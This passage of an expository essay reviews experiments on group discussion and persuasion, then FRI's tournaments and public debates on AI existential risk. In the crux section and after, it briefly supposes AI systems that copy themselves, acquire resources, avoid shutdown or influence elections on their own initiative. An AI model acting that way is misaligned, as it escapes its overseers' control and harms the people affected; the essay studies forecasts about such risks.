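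A larger experiment used a different puzzle. Paul is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? Most people answer that it can't be determined, because they don't know whether Linda is married. But the answer is yes either way. A married Linda would be looking at the unmarried Patrick, and an unmarried Linda would have the married Paul looking at her.

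Among 166 people who gave the usual wrong answer to the puzzle, 65 switched after reading an argument for the right one, and 62 of them could then explain it correctly. None of the 19 people who had solved the puzzle switched to the wrong answer. Confidence made no clear difference. Among people who started with the wrong answer, 42 percent of the more confident half switched, compared with 36 percent of the less confident half.

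The argument might have persuaded people only because it sounded clever. To check this, Trouche and colleagues asked other people whether a married person was looking at another *married* person, which really can't be determined, and then showed them the same arguments as before. Only 1 of the 26 people who had answered correctly was persuaded.

They then had students in Switzerland solve the original puzzle alone and again in groups of three to five. In the 22 groups they analyzed, 22 percent of the students were right at first and 63 percent after discussion. Eleven groups included at least one person who had solved the puzzle, and all 11 adopted the right answer, although in four of them the most confident member had a wrong answer. In five groups, one person persuaded several others who had all agreed. Three groups found the answer even though no member had started with it.

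Of the 55 students whose groups had reached the right answer, 31 then solved two new puzzles of the same kind on their own. The answer to one was "cannot be determined", so a student who had only learned to answer "yes" would have got that one wrong.

Eleven groups are not many, but the results with 10-year-olds were similar. In one problem, a girl's favorite book is 33rd from the left on her shelf and 44th from the right, and the children had to say how many books she has. The answer is 76, not 77, because adding the two numbers counts the favorite book twice. On this problem and another, 14 of the 15 groups that included a child with the right answer adopted it. In 12 of those 15 groups, another child was the most confident, and 11 of the 12 still chose the right answer.

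These results don't contradict Zarnoth and Sniezek as much as they seem to. Trouche and colleagues counted people as right only if they could justify their answer, and deliberately chose problems on which arguments were likely to matter most. The results show that people can ignore confidence when someone gives them a good argument, but not how often they do so on problems that are harder to explain.

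### How an answer spreads through a room

When a group is too large for one member to talk to everyone, the people she persuades have to persuade others. Claidière, Trouche and Mercier studied this in *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs* (2017) with 226 psychology students in Lyon, divided into 12 groups that averaged 19 people. The students worked on the bat-and-ball problem and the puzzle about Linda. For about five minutes they worked alone, writing down their current answer at regular intervals. Students in six of the groups could then talk to the people next to them. In the other six, students could look at their neighbors' answers but could not speak.

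The right answer spread quickly in the groups that talked, even in two where only 2 of 14 and 3 of 24 people had it at first. Seeing other people's answers did not speed up improvement on either problem. The silent students often saw a correct answer written by the person beside them but had no way to learn why it was correct.

In one group, nobody had the right answer before the discussion, and everyone was still wrong after it. A few groups in the earlier experiment discovered an answer that none of their members had started with, so this can happen, but not reliably.

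Claidière and colleagues tested whether arguments get worse as people repeat them. In their online experiment, 423 people passed written arguments about the Linda puzzle along chains of eight "generations". Each person answered the puzzle, read an argument by someone in the previous generation, gave a final answer and wrote their own argument. The arguments remained about equally persuasive along the chains. People usually rebuilt the argument in their own words, and some of their versions were clearer than the ones they had read.

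However, the researchers helped the arguments survive by passing on only complete and correct ones at each generation. In a related experiment, 59 people changed their minds after reading a complete argument, and 39 of them wrote a complete one afterward. The other 20 had the right answer but could not have passed on a full explanation. Incomplete arguments persuaded 22 percent of readers who had the usual wrong answer, compared with 50 percent for complete ones. But 18 of the 26 people persuaded by incomplete arguments worked out the missing steps and wrote a complete argument.

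A puzzle about Linda contains everything a person needs to check the answer, but most people who believe that the Earth goes around the sun have never checked it and rely on teachers and scientists. Mercier and colleagues (2019), in *Obstacles to the spread of unintuitive beliefs*, found that beliefs that depend on trusting experts are harder to pass on. They gave people in the United States and Japan direct evidence that they should defer to an expert on a visual task, and most adopted the expert's answer. But when these people tried to convince others, only a minority mentioned the expert's skill. A second group, who only read about that skill, deferred to the expert less often.

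### When discussion spreads the wrong answer

Trouche and colleagues got a different result on one of the problems they gave the 10-year-olds. The children had to work out how much a stamp collector makes if he buys a stamp for 60 euros, sells it for 70, buys it back for 80 and sells it for 90. The answer is 20 euros, 10 on each sale, but many people say 10. Thirteen groups included a child who had the right answer and could justify it, but only 8 of those groups adopted it. In several of the others, a confident child with a wrong answer persuaded the group. Researchers in the 1960s had seen the same thing in pairs of adults.

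The child with the right answer could add up the sums, but probably couldn't explain what was wrong with the other answer. That answer seems reasonable because buying the stamp back for 10 euros more than he sold it for appears to cancel the first profit. In another study, the share of undergraduates who gave this wrong answer fell from 46 to 12 percent when the problem involved two different objects, because the second purchase then doesn't seem to undo the first sale. So to be persuaded, people sometimes need to hear why the wrong answer looked right as well as a correct argument.

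Discussion can also make a group less accurate. In a 1993 study, Iris Levin and Sara Druyan gave children a physics problem that required them to distinguish ordinary speed from angular speed, which is how fast something turns. The more confident children were wrong, but they persuaded the others. The children had probably never come across the idea of angular speed, and Trouche and colleagues suggest that, given what they knew, they may have had better reasons for the wrong answer than for the right one. If so, the children responded to arguments as Mercier and Sperber would expect and became less accurate as a result.

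Patrick Laughlin and Alan Ellis explained in 1986 what a problem and a group need if the right answer is to win. They call an answer "demonstrable" when four conditions hold:

- The members agree on a system for judging answers, such as arithmetic.
- They have enough information to find the answer.
- Those who can't solve the problem know enough to recognize a correct solution when someone proposes it.
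- The person who has solved it has the ability, motivation and time to explain it to them.

The children who disagreed about speed failed the third condition, and those who couldn't explain the stamp problem arguably failed the fourth. Someone can also fail the fourth by keeping quiet. In 2013, Nicholas Aramovich and James Larson found that people who were the only ones in their group with the right answer sometimes didn't speak up if they lacked confidence.

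Experts can fail the first condition too. Keith Stanovich and Richard West showed people arguments for two answers to a base-rate problem, and people found the textbook answer no more convincing than the other. Stanovich and West pointed out that specialists had argued for years about which answer was correct.

Whether an answer is demonstrable depends partly on the group. A proof that would settle a question among mathematicians would leave most other people relying on the mathematicians' word. If the people in a discussion can't recognize a correct solution, their agreement may therefore give an outsider little reason to think they are right.

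### Disagreement, shared interests and arguments

Demonstrability concerns the problem and what people know about it. Political scientists and psychologists have also asked what kind of conversation a group needs. In *Reasoning Is for Arguing* (2012), Mercier and Landemore try to explain why some experiments on public deliberation succeeded and others failed. They rely on the argumentative theory's prediction that reasoning works best when people with different opinions produce arguments and evaluate one another's.

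Mercier adds that the people talking must share some interest in getting the answer right. A couple choosing an apartment will both have to live there, so each has a reason to listen even when they want different things. Opposing lawyers in court don't have that reason. The debaters Schwardmann and colleagues studied were also trying to win, which may help explain why an hour of hearing the other side did not clearly undo the effect of arguing for their own. But the questions they debated were also harder to settle than a logic puzzle, which is another possible explanation.

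Maciejovsky and Budescu complicate both requirements. They replaced group discussion of the Wason task with competitive auctions, in which people's interests conflicted. Participants still learned to solve the task as well as members of ordinary groups did, and they applied what they had learned to new problems. Maciejovsky and Budescu attribute this to pooled information and to payments that showed participants how well they had done. A group that gets quick feedback may therefore need less cooperation and less argument than one without feedback, whose members have only one another's reasons to go on.

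How people conduct the discussion also matters. According to Mercier, deliberation tends to work better in groups that are not too large, with members who face each other and take turns. People can then reply to an objection and hear what the objector thinks of the reply. But someone reading a newspaper article may think of an objection that the author could easily answer, never hear the answer, and end up surer of her original view. In a later chapter, Moshman emphasizes respect for reasons and for the people who offer them, and warns that groups can also be less rational than their members.

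Mercier and his collaborators proposed most of these explanations and ran many of the experiments. But Moshman and Geil published their result well before Mercier and Sperber's 2011 article, as did Laughlin and Ellis, so the central finding does not depend on work by the theory's supporters.

### Groups that already agree

Groups of like-minded people often end a discussion with a more extreme version of the view they started with, which psychologists call group polarization. David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie tested this in Colorado with residents of mostly liberal Boulder and mostly conservative Colorado Springs. Participants discussed climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions in small groups with others from their own city, and recorded their opinions privately before and after.

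The Boulder groups generally became more liberal and the Colorado Springs groups more conservative. Members of each group also came to agree more with one another, which widened the gap between the two cities relative to the differences within them. Participants gave their final answers privately, so they were probably not just saying what their neighbors wanted to hear, although they may have trusted their neighbors' opinions without being persuaded by their reasons. The study had only ten groups, all from one state, and the researchers had chosen participants who fitted their city's political reputation.

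This can happen without anyone reasoning badly. Suppose five people are inclined to support a new bridge, and each knows three reasons for building it and one against. If the reasons in favor are all different and the reason against is the same, then after they talk, each knows fifteen reasons for the bridge and still only one against. It makes sense for them to grow more confident when they learn good new reasons. But they would be making a mistake if they forgot that they heard so few objections because nobody who opposed the bridge was there.

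Some political theorists regard this as a serious objection to the idea that citizens should settle questions by talking. Landemore and Mercier (2012), in *Talking it out with others vs. deliberation within*, discuss the objection as the "law of group polarization". On the argumentative theory, groups polarize when their members argue without disagreeing, so polarization counts against gathering like-minded people and not against discussion in general. That reply is plausible, but no result could count against the theory if its supporters judged whether a group had disagreed only after seeing how well it did. Researchers can avoid this problem by measuring opinions before the discussion begins, as Schkade and his colleagues did.

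Like-minded groups don't always become more extreme, either. In 2019, Joshua Becker, Ethan Porter and Damon Centola asked Democrats and Republicans factual questions that the parties tend to answer differently. People could revise their estimates after seeing those of others in their own party. Their estimates became more accurate, and the two parties' estimates moved closer together. Participants saw only one another's numbers, so they couldn't give one another more reasons to favor one side. People who already agree may do better to compare estimates than to exchange arguments for their shared view.

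### Questions nobody can settle in the room

No one can demonstrate that a political or economic forecast is correct when it is made, but events eventually show whose forecast was closer. Mercier compares how much discussion helps with different kinds of task. On problems with a demonstrable answer, groups in some studies did two or three times as well as individuals. Discussion also helped with forecasting, medical diagnosis, judicial decisions and detecting lies, but the improvement was closer to 10 to 30 percent.

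The largest study of forecasting in groups began in 2011, when a research agency of the US intelligence community sponsored a tournament on questions about world events. Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led one of the competing projects. They randomly assigned some volunteers to forecast alone and others to work in online teams, and the teams were more accurate. Each forecaster's score depended on the squared difference between the probability she gave and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Someone who gave 90 percent to an event that never happened had an error of 0.81, while someone who gave it 60 percent had an error of 0.36. Because the scoring penalized confident mistakes so heavily, team members had a reason to welcome an objection that made them less certain.

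The random assignment shows that working in a team helped, but not that arguing was the reason. Team members also shared news and could see one another's forecasts, and they may have tried harder because others were relying on them. Most of the questions had answers within months, so forecasters could learn whose judgment to trust. A team forecasting events fifty years away could also exchange arguments, but it would have no scores to learn from.

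Estimating a fact that nobody in the group knows is a similar task. In 2018, Joaquin Navajas and colleagues described an experiment with 5,180 people at a live event in Buenos Aires. People first worked alone to estimate quantities such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, then agreed on answers to some of the same questions in groups of five. The average of just four groups' answers was more accurate than the average of the thousands of answers given alone.

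Averaging many people's guesses works because some guess too high and others too low, so it doesn't correct an error that most of them share. If nearly everyone underestimates a tower's height, the average will still be too low after another thousand guesses. In a group of five, one person may know how many floors a tall building has and use that to estimate the tower's height, and the others can see that her method is better than a guess. Navajas and colleagues' comparison suggests that discussion corrected some errors that averaging could not. But the groups could also have improved by giving more weight to whoever seemed to know the most.

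Many political questions have no answer that anyone can look up. In a deliberative poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed, organizers invite a random sample of citizens to discuss policy. Participants read balanced briefing materials, talk in small groups with a moderator and question experts from different sides. They answer the same survey before and after. In 2019, more than 500 American voters spent a long weekend discussing five major issues. Supporters of the two main parties moved closer together on many of the proposals that had divided them most, compared with a control group that did not attend.

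The contrast with Colorado is encouraging but doesn't show which part of the event made the difference. The organizers mixed people with different opinions and also supplied information and moderators. Mercier cites evidence that deliberation has a benefit beyond that of the information. In some of these studies, better arguments changed more minds, but in one analysis repeating an argument seemed to matter more than its quality. Landemore and Mercier discuss the objection that people in such experiments change their minds mainly by thinking privately. But private thinking can draw on the discussion, as when a person goes over someone else's objection on her way home.

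It is also unclear what counts as success in a deliberative poll. When a group agrees that the ball costs 5 cents, anyone can check the answer. When Democrats and Republicans move closer together on immigration, they may have corrected each other's mistakes or just become more polite. Organizers can test whether participants know more facts afterward, but the remaining disagreement may be about values. Deliberative polls are therefore better evidence that mixed groups can avoid polarization than that they find the truth.

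### What a group needs

- Someone must have the right answer, or part of it. The group in Lyon in which nobody did stayed wrong, as Claidière and colleagues reported.
- Members have to disagree at the start. Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie found that groups from a single political camp became more extreme.
- They must give reasons and not only announce conclusions. In the experiment by Claidière and colleagues, the right answer spread rapidly only when students could talk. This matters less when people are estimating numbers, as the study by Becker, Porter and Centola suggests.
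- The others must be able to recognize a good answer, and whoever has it must be able to explain it. The stamp problem that Trouche and colleagues used shows what can happen when the explanation is difficult.
- Members should want to be right more than they want to win. Mercier argues for this, but the evidence is weaker than for the other conditions, since competitors in the auctions run by Maciejovsky and Budescu learned just as well when their payments showed how they were doing.
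- If nobody can demonstrate the answer during the discussion, later feedback helps people learn whose judgment to trust. Tetlock and Mellers's forecasters had it, although their experiment did not test how well teams would have done without it.

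## What happened when people argued about AI risk in groups

Tetlock and Mellers's forecasters learned within months whose judgment to trust. People who disagree about whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100 can't learn this so quickly, and nobody can demonstrate the answer to them in the meantime. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has twice brought such people together to argue, and both times their views remained far apart.

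### A tournament that rewarded persuasion

FRI held its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants included experts on threats such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics, as well as "superforecasters", people with strong records of predicting near-term events. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, they went through four stages of forecasting and discussion. FRI designed the process to encourage accurate forecasts and persuasive explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate, whereas in most debates a speaker can win by persuading others of something false.

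Nobody can check a forecast about 2100 in time to reward the forecaster for being right. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that the median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38 percent. For a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the medians were 12 percent and 2.13 percent. Neither group persuaded the other much, although they often agreed about what AI would be able to do in the next few years.

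Some readers suspected that the participants hadn't argued enough, or hadn't heard from the right people. The blogger Scott Alexander pointed out that many participants had hardly come across the argument that AI could cause human extinction before, and that they had many other questions to discuss. Peter McCluskey, who took part, noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. He also admitted that he was unprepared to explain why he disagreed with people who thought the recent advances were hype. He had spent so much time on the forum LessWrong that he had mostly forgotten smart people could think so. Mercier and Sperber would expect this lack of preparation in someone whose usual listeners don't object.

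### Eleven skeptics and eleven concerned

FRI ran a smaller project in April and May 2023 to find out whether more and better argument would help. It was an adversarial collaboration, like the study of political rigidity by Bowes and colleagues. Rosenberg and colleagues published it in *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025).

FRI chose 11 skeptics from the tournament, nine superforecasters and two experts, who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1 percent and had explained their forecasts well. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew a lot about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, had recommended or approved them. Both groups forecast the chance that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, meaning either extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers.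 A population that stayed below one million for a million years would count.

The participants argued on an online forum for eight weeks. Every two weeks, each of them also had a video call with someone from the other side. On these calls, they summarized each other's views and looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change their minds. Moderators led about 35 of the calls and stepped in on the forum when an exchange became combative. FRI paid participants by the hour, regardless of what they concluded.

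The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31, partly because FRI suggested extra work to the skeptics. It asked them to read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky on why this century may be the most important in history, and most of them attended three question-and-answer sessions with experts on AI risk. The project was therefore a better test of whether skeptics would change their minds after hearing the case for concern than of the reverse.

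### Who moved, and why

| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Skeptics, start | Skeptics, end | Concerned, start | Concerned, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.10% | 0.12% | 25% | 20% |
| Mean | 0.54% | 0.46% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Lowest | 0.0000001% | 0.0001% | 4% | 2.4% |
| Highest | 3% | 2% | 65% | 55% |

Five skeptics raised their forecasts, four lowered theirs and one corrected a typing error, so the skeptics' median forecast rose slightly while their mean fell. Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs.

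Three of those six gave a reason that had little to do with the project. The AI system GPT-4 had just come out, and they thought governments and the public were responding to the danger better than they had expected. One of them lowered his or her forecast from 60 to 30 percent, partly for this reason. The fourth had learned more about how often other species died out after humans appeared. The fifth had moved some probability from existential catastrophe to AI taking control without causing one, and the sixth gave no explanation. So by their own accounts, argument could explain at most three of the six changes.

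Participants' own accounts of why they changed their minds may not be reliable, as Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers showed. The effect of an argument is also hard to separate from the effect of the news. Several skeptics argued that people would notice the danger and put up guardrails. A concerned participant who heard this in April and read about new AI regulation in May might credit the regulation for easing their concern, even if the skeptic's argument had made the regulation seem more important.

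Rosenberg and colleagues also asked for the chance that AI would kill more than 60 percent of humanity within five years. The median answer was 32 percent in the concerned group and 1 percent in the skeptical group, so the remaining disagreement wasn't about whether a few people might survive in remote places.

### Whether they understood each other

At the end of the project, FRI asked participants for the three best arguments on each side. The skeptics thought that:

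- many things would have to go wrong in a short time
- killing everyone is hard
- theoretical arguments deserve little weight without real examples
- there is too little evidence that AI systems would want to harm people
- people will probably learn to control these systems
- 2100 is too soon.

The concerned participants listed much the same points on the skeptics' behalf, although the researchers' summary doesn't list the last one separately. The skeptics could also explain why the concerned participants worried about fast progress, commercial pressure and the difficulty of giving AI systems the right aims.

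Both sides also used the same form of argument in opposite directions. The skeptics said that extinction requires many things to go wrong, and the concerned said that survival requires many things to go right. To use invented numbers, suppose a catastrophe needs five steps, each with a 25 percent chance once the earlier ones have happened. Its probability is then 0.25⁵, or about 0.1 percent. If survival instead needs five things to go right, each with a 95 percent chance, its probability is 0.95⁵, or about 77 percent, which leaves a 23 percent chance of catastrophe. Both results are close to the groups' starting medians. The arithmetic is correct in both cases, so to settle the matter the two sides would have to agree on which list of steps describes the world.

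Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that misunderstanding was probably not the main cause of the disagreement. But the researchers themselves judged how well the summaries matched, and some participants complained that the other side had misunderstood them. Three of the 11 concerned participants were dissatisfied with the skeptics as a group, and one skeptic was dissatisfied with the concerned group. A stricter test would have mixed real arguments with the other side's imitations and checked whether people could tell them apart. Someone can also repeat an argument accurately without looking for what might be right about it.

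In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger says there is no evidence that participants would have agreed after 1,000 hours. Nobody spent that long, so there is no evidence against it either, but 80 hours is far more than most people ever spend on an argument about AI.

### The search for a crux

The participants and researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, nearly all of which would be settled by 2030. Participants forecast 33 of the most promising, spending about ten minutes on each, and spent about an hour on each of four questions. For every question, they estimated how likely a yes was and how it would change their forecast of catastrophe.

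The best crux for bringing the sides together was whether evaluators would conclude by December 31, 2030 that the most advanced AI models can work out how to copy themselves without help, acquire resources, and avoid being shut down outside a controlled setting. The evaluators would be METR (then called ARC Evals), which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group. The median concerned participant gave such a finding a 25 percent chance, and the median skeptic gave it 1 percent.

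Rosenberg and colleagues show how this would affect a typical pair, whom they call Blake and Yael. Blake, a skeptic, put the chance of catastrophe at 0.2 percent and Yael put it at 22.9 percent, a gap of 22.7 points.

| | Blake | Yael | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the answer is yes | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Forecast of catastrophe if yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | about 30 points |
| Forecast of catastrophe if no | 0.196% | 19.4% | about 19 points |

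A yes would widen the gap between them, because it would alarm Yael and hardly affect Blake. Only a no would bring them closer, by making Yael less worried. The researchers combined the pair's estimates into a 22 percent chance of a yes. Weighting the gap after each answer by its probability gives an expected gap of about 21.7 points, 1 point less than before. The researchers calculated a reduction of 1.2 points, or about 5 percent of the gap.

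Anyone who thinks a catastrophe is very unlikely has to expect that little will change her mind, though this may look like stubbornness. Suppose a skeptic puts the chance at 0.1 percent. If she thought there was a 20 percent chance of seeing evidence that would raise it to 1 percent, her estimate should already be at least 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 percent. To be consistent, she can think such evidence has at most a 10 percent chance of appearing. The median skeptic did say that a yes to the question about dangerous abilities would raise the forecast tenfold, to 1 percent.

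Many popular topics turned out not to be cruxes. The median person on each side said it would make no difference to their view of AI risk whether the US economy grew unusually fast by 2030, or whether the government required companies to test AI systems before releasing them.

The two sides were much closer about the distant future. Both saw about a 90 percent chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. When FRI asked about a wider set of disasters over the next thousand years, including the loss of half the population and a collapse in well-being, the skeptical median was 30 percent and the concerned median was 40 percent. One skeptic said that "a 1% risk is a high risk". But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median skeptic expected this by 2450.

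### Why so few minds changed

One explanation is that the question has no demonstrable answer. Laughlin and Ellis's conditions for a right answer to win include having enough information to find it, and nobody has that information about 2100. This would explain why people understood each other's arguments but still disagreed, and why they responded more to events than to debate. The explanation doesn't depend on anyone's motives, and it comes from work published long before the project, so supporters of the argumentative theory didn't invent it to excuse a disappointing result. But it explains only why no one had to give way, not why one median was more than 150 times the other at the end.

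It also leaves open whether the discussion made anyone's forecasts more accurate. Tetlock and Mellers could score forecasts against what happened, so they could show that teams made better ones. Nobody could tell whether the skeptics and the concerned both improved their forecasts a little in these eight weeks, and even if the two groups had agreed, they might both have been wrong.

Differences in how much people trust long theoretical arguments could explain the size of the gap. Someone who thinks such arguments usually fail will give little weight to the claim that capable AI systems will seek power, however well it is argued, but should change her mind when she sees a system do it. The answers about cruxes fit this explanation well. FRI asked how participants' estimates would change if, by 2030, most people who had thought carefully about how to give AI systems the right aims agreed on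 a theoretical solution. The median concerned participant's estimate would drop to 2 percent, while the median skeptic's wouldn't change. Skeptics responded more to demonstrations, such as an AI system influencing an election on its own initiative.

The two groups also started from different assumptions. The skeptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, while the concerned began from the extinction of large animals on most continents after people arrived. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* adds that skeptics generally think the world is more resilient. These attitudes could have produced the forecasts, but a skeptic could also have first felt that extinction is absurd and then decided that theoretical arguments are weak, as Haidt suspects happens in the abortion debate. The project can't show which came first, because it recorded the attitudes and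 forecasts of people who had already held both for years. Researchers could learn more about the order by having the same people judge long theoretical arguments about subjects on which they have no opinion.

Participants also cared what their peers thought. Among the questions that would be settled by 2030, the most informative for the skeptics was whether the median superforecaster would come to put the chance of extinction from AI at 5 percent or more. For the concerned, it was whether at least three of five named AI safety researchers would say they had halved their own estimates. The median concerned forecast would drop to 6 percent if they did and rise to about 32 percent if they didn't, which both sides thought more likely. The median skeptic's forecast wouldn't change either way, so Rosenberg and colleagues expect the answer, on balance, to widen the disagreement.

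Peer influence would lead people to change their minds when their friends do, but so would ordinary trust in people with good judgment, like Clara's trust in the AI company's tests. Rosenberg and colleagues think such trust is the likelier explanation, but they leave the task of distinguishing it from conformity to future work. Participants were also only predicting what would change their minds. Nisbett and Wilson give reason to doubt that people know this about themselves, and someone who sees herself as independent may underestimate how much her friends affect her.

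Motivated reasoning is the remaining possible explanation. Rosenberg and colleagues raise it, citing research, including work by Kunda and by Mercier and Sperber, on why explicit argument might not determine what people believe. A concerned researcher may have built a career on the danger, and a superforecaster may be proud of not getting carried away by dramatic predictions. FRI also recruited people as members of opposing groups, and some of them wrote about the "risk-skeptic team" and the "risk-concerned team". Little and Nunnari found signs of motivated reasoning when people knew in advance which side they would argue, so FRI's format may have encouraged it.

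The changes in forecasts don't fit a simple version of this explanation. If the concerned participants mainly wanted to defend their view, it is odd that six lowered their forecasts and none raised them. But they may also have wanted to believe that humanity would survive, and good news about regulation gave them a reason to. It is easy to find a motive afterward for almost any result. FRI didn't measure motives or assign people to sides at random, as Schwardmann and colleagues did with debaters, so it couldn't compare people who had a motive with people who had only different earlier beliefs.

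Of the four explanations, the lack of a demonstrable answer and differences in how much people trust theory have the most direct support. The evidence on peer influence is suggestive, and there is almost none on motives. All four explanations could be true at once. A person who can't check an argument about the year 2100 has to rely on something else, such as her general view of such arguments, her friends' opinions or what she would like to be true.

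### Two audiences

The FRI participants had settled views before they started, and some listeners are easier to persuade. On March 11, 2026, about 180 people came to a Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised objections he had collected from colleagues and others. The audience asked questions at the end.

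Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after the event and reported the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. Eighty-nine people answered both surveys. They estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power if companies could develop it largely unimpeded. Their median estimate rose from 50 to 70 percent.

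This makes the change sound larger than it was. People chose from seven ranges, such as 40 to 60 percent, and the median can jump a whole range when a few people near the middle move up. The average rose by only about 6 points, and 54 of the 89 didn't change their answer. Still, 29 people moved up and only 6 moved down. People who had heard only a little about the subject were the most likely to move up.

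| How much they had heard before | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

*One person who had heard nothing before is left out.*

All the groups started with similar estimates, so the newcomers were not catching up with people who already knew the arguments. After the event, people who had known less tended to be more worried than people who had known more. The experts may have already heard the best objections, or been reluctant to change their minds. Only two of the ten experts changed their estimates, so their result could easily be chance.

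The newcomers may have responded sensibly to an argument they hadn't heard before, or they may have given it too much weight because they heard from one advocate and relied on a moderator for the other side. Yudkowsky's advice to be most careful when hearing one side of a question for the first time also applies to his own book. The newcomers' confidence in their estimates also rose more than anyone else's. Kestin and Soares see this as a sign that people had updated their beliefs, but a one-sided presentation can also make people more confident.

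The survey had no control group of people who stayed away and answered twice, so it can't show how much answers would have changed anyway. The attendees had chosen to come, and some may have felt they were expected to give a higher number after the talk, even though their answers were anonymous. Kestin and Soares acknowledge most of these limits. The survey also can't show whether any of the new opinions lasted to the next day.

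An audience in Canada had moved slightly the other way three years earlier. In a public debate on June 22, 2023, Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued that AI research and development poses an existential threat, and Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued that it does not. The share of the audience that agreed with Bengio and Tegmark fell from 67 percent before the debate to 64 percent afterward. The organizer's page, Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023), lists this as a win for LeCun and Mitchell.

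The change in the vote may mean very little. According to Karl von Wendt's post *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* and the comments on it, the voting system broke down, so the organizers collected the final votes by email. Nobody outside the organizing team knows how many people replied. If some people who voted before the debate didn't vote again, the result could change by 3 points without anyone changing their mind.

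The net swing in a debate's votes can be smaller than the number of people who changed their minds. An item posted by Munk Debates (2023) confused the two when it stated that only 3 percent of the audience had changed their opinions. If 15 people in every hundred had switched from yes to no and 12 from no to yes, the swing would be 3 points, but 27 would have changed their minds. To count them, the organizers would have had to match each person's two votes, as Kestin and Soares did. Before the debate, 92 percent of the audience said they were prepared to change their minds, but that doesn't show how many did.

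Von Wendt says he would have been among the 8 percent who weren't prepared to change their minds. He had expected Bengio and Tegmark to win easily, thought their arguments were far stronger, and was surprised by the vote. A commenter who had watched the same debate thought that LeCun and Mitchell had made the best points and that Tegmark had attacked positions nobody held. Each preferred the arguments for the side he already favored, like the people who read about the death penalty in the experiment by Lord and colleagues. Yet the commenter said he had moved toward Bengio's view, mostly because LeCun and Mitchell had told him only things he already knew and agreed with.

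The results are compatible with the idea that the Harvard audience became more worried because it heard mainly from one side, while the balanced debate in Canada left people's views unchanged. But they don't establish it, because different people answered different questions at the two events, which were nearly three years apart, and the Canadian vote is too unreliable to be strong evidence.

### How the early forecasts turned out

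By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions from the 2022 tournament had answers, which gave participants a little of the feedback they had lacked. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters by more.

| What happened | Chance that experts had given it | Chance that superforecasters had given it |
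|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| AI's score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| AI's score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

This is one reason, not four, to trust the experts more about how fast AI will improve, because a single trend that ran faster than expected could have produced all four results. Across all 38 questions, including those on subjects such as renewable energy and nuclear weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate. On average, individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that predicted no change. More accurate forecasters weren't consistently more or less worried about the long-term risks.

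The surprise about AI progress won't necessarily bring the two sides together, because the skeptics in the second project didn't rely mainly on slow progress in mathematics. When FRI asked them to forecast catastrophe depending on whether AI solved novel math problems by 2030, the median skeptic gave 0.12 percent if it did and 0.10 percent if it didn't. They doubted that a very capable system would have both the goal of killing everyone and the ability to do it. A concerned reader may reply that someone who was wrong about AI progress should also be less sure about what a capable system would do, which seems fair, but it's unclear how much less sure.

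The question about dangerous abilities was still open when Rosenberg and colleagues reported on the project. It can be answered yes at any time before the end of 2030, but it can't be answered no until then. A yes requires an evaluator to conclude that the most advanced models have all three abilities, so a system that copied itself in a test but was easy to switch off wouldn't be enough. Even after a clear yes, each side may again see what it expected to see. Avoiding shutdown could mean renting computers from several companies so that one copy survives when another is deleted, or breaking into a secure data center, which is much harder. One skeptic had already pointed out that a system might have the three abilities only barely, and that people would respond by adding safeguards.

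The forecasts that Rosenberg and colleagues published from the 22 participants date from the spring of 2023, so they can't show whether the participants have changed their minds since. Finding out would require new forecasts from the same people, along with the reasons for any change, collected before the participants had time to agree on an explanation.

### Opponents who wrote down what they shared

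Two widely read forecasts from April 2025 present opposite views of AI. *AI 2027* describes a future in which AI systems automate AI research and soon far exceed human abilities. *AI as Normal Technology* argues that AI will spread gradually, as electricity and the internet did. In November 2025, their authors published a joint statement in the magazine Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which lists 11 points of agreement (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025).

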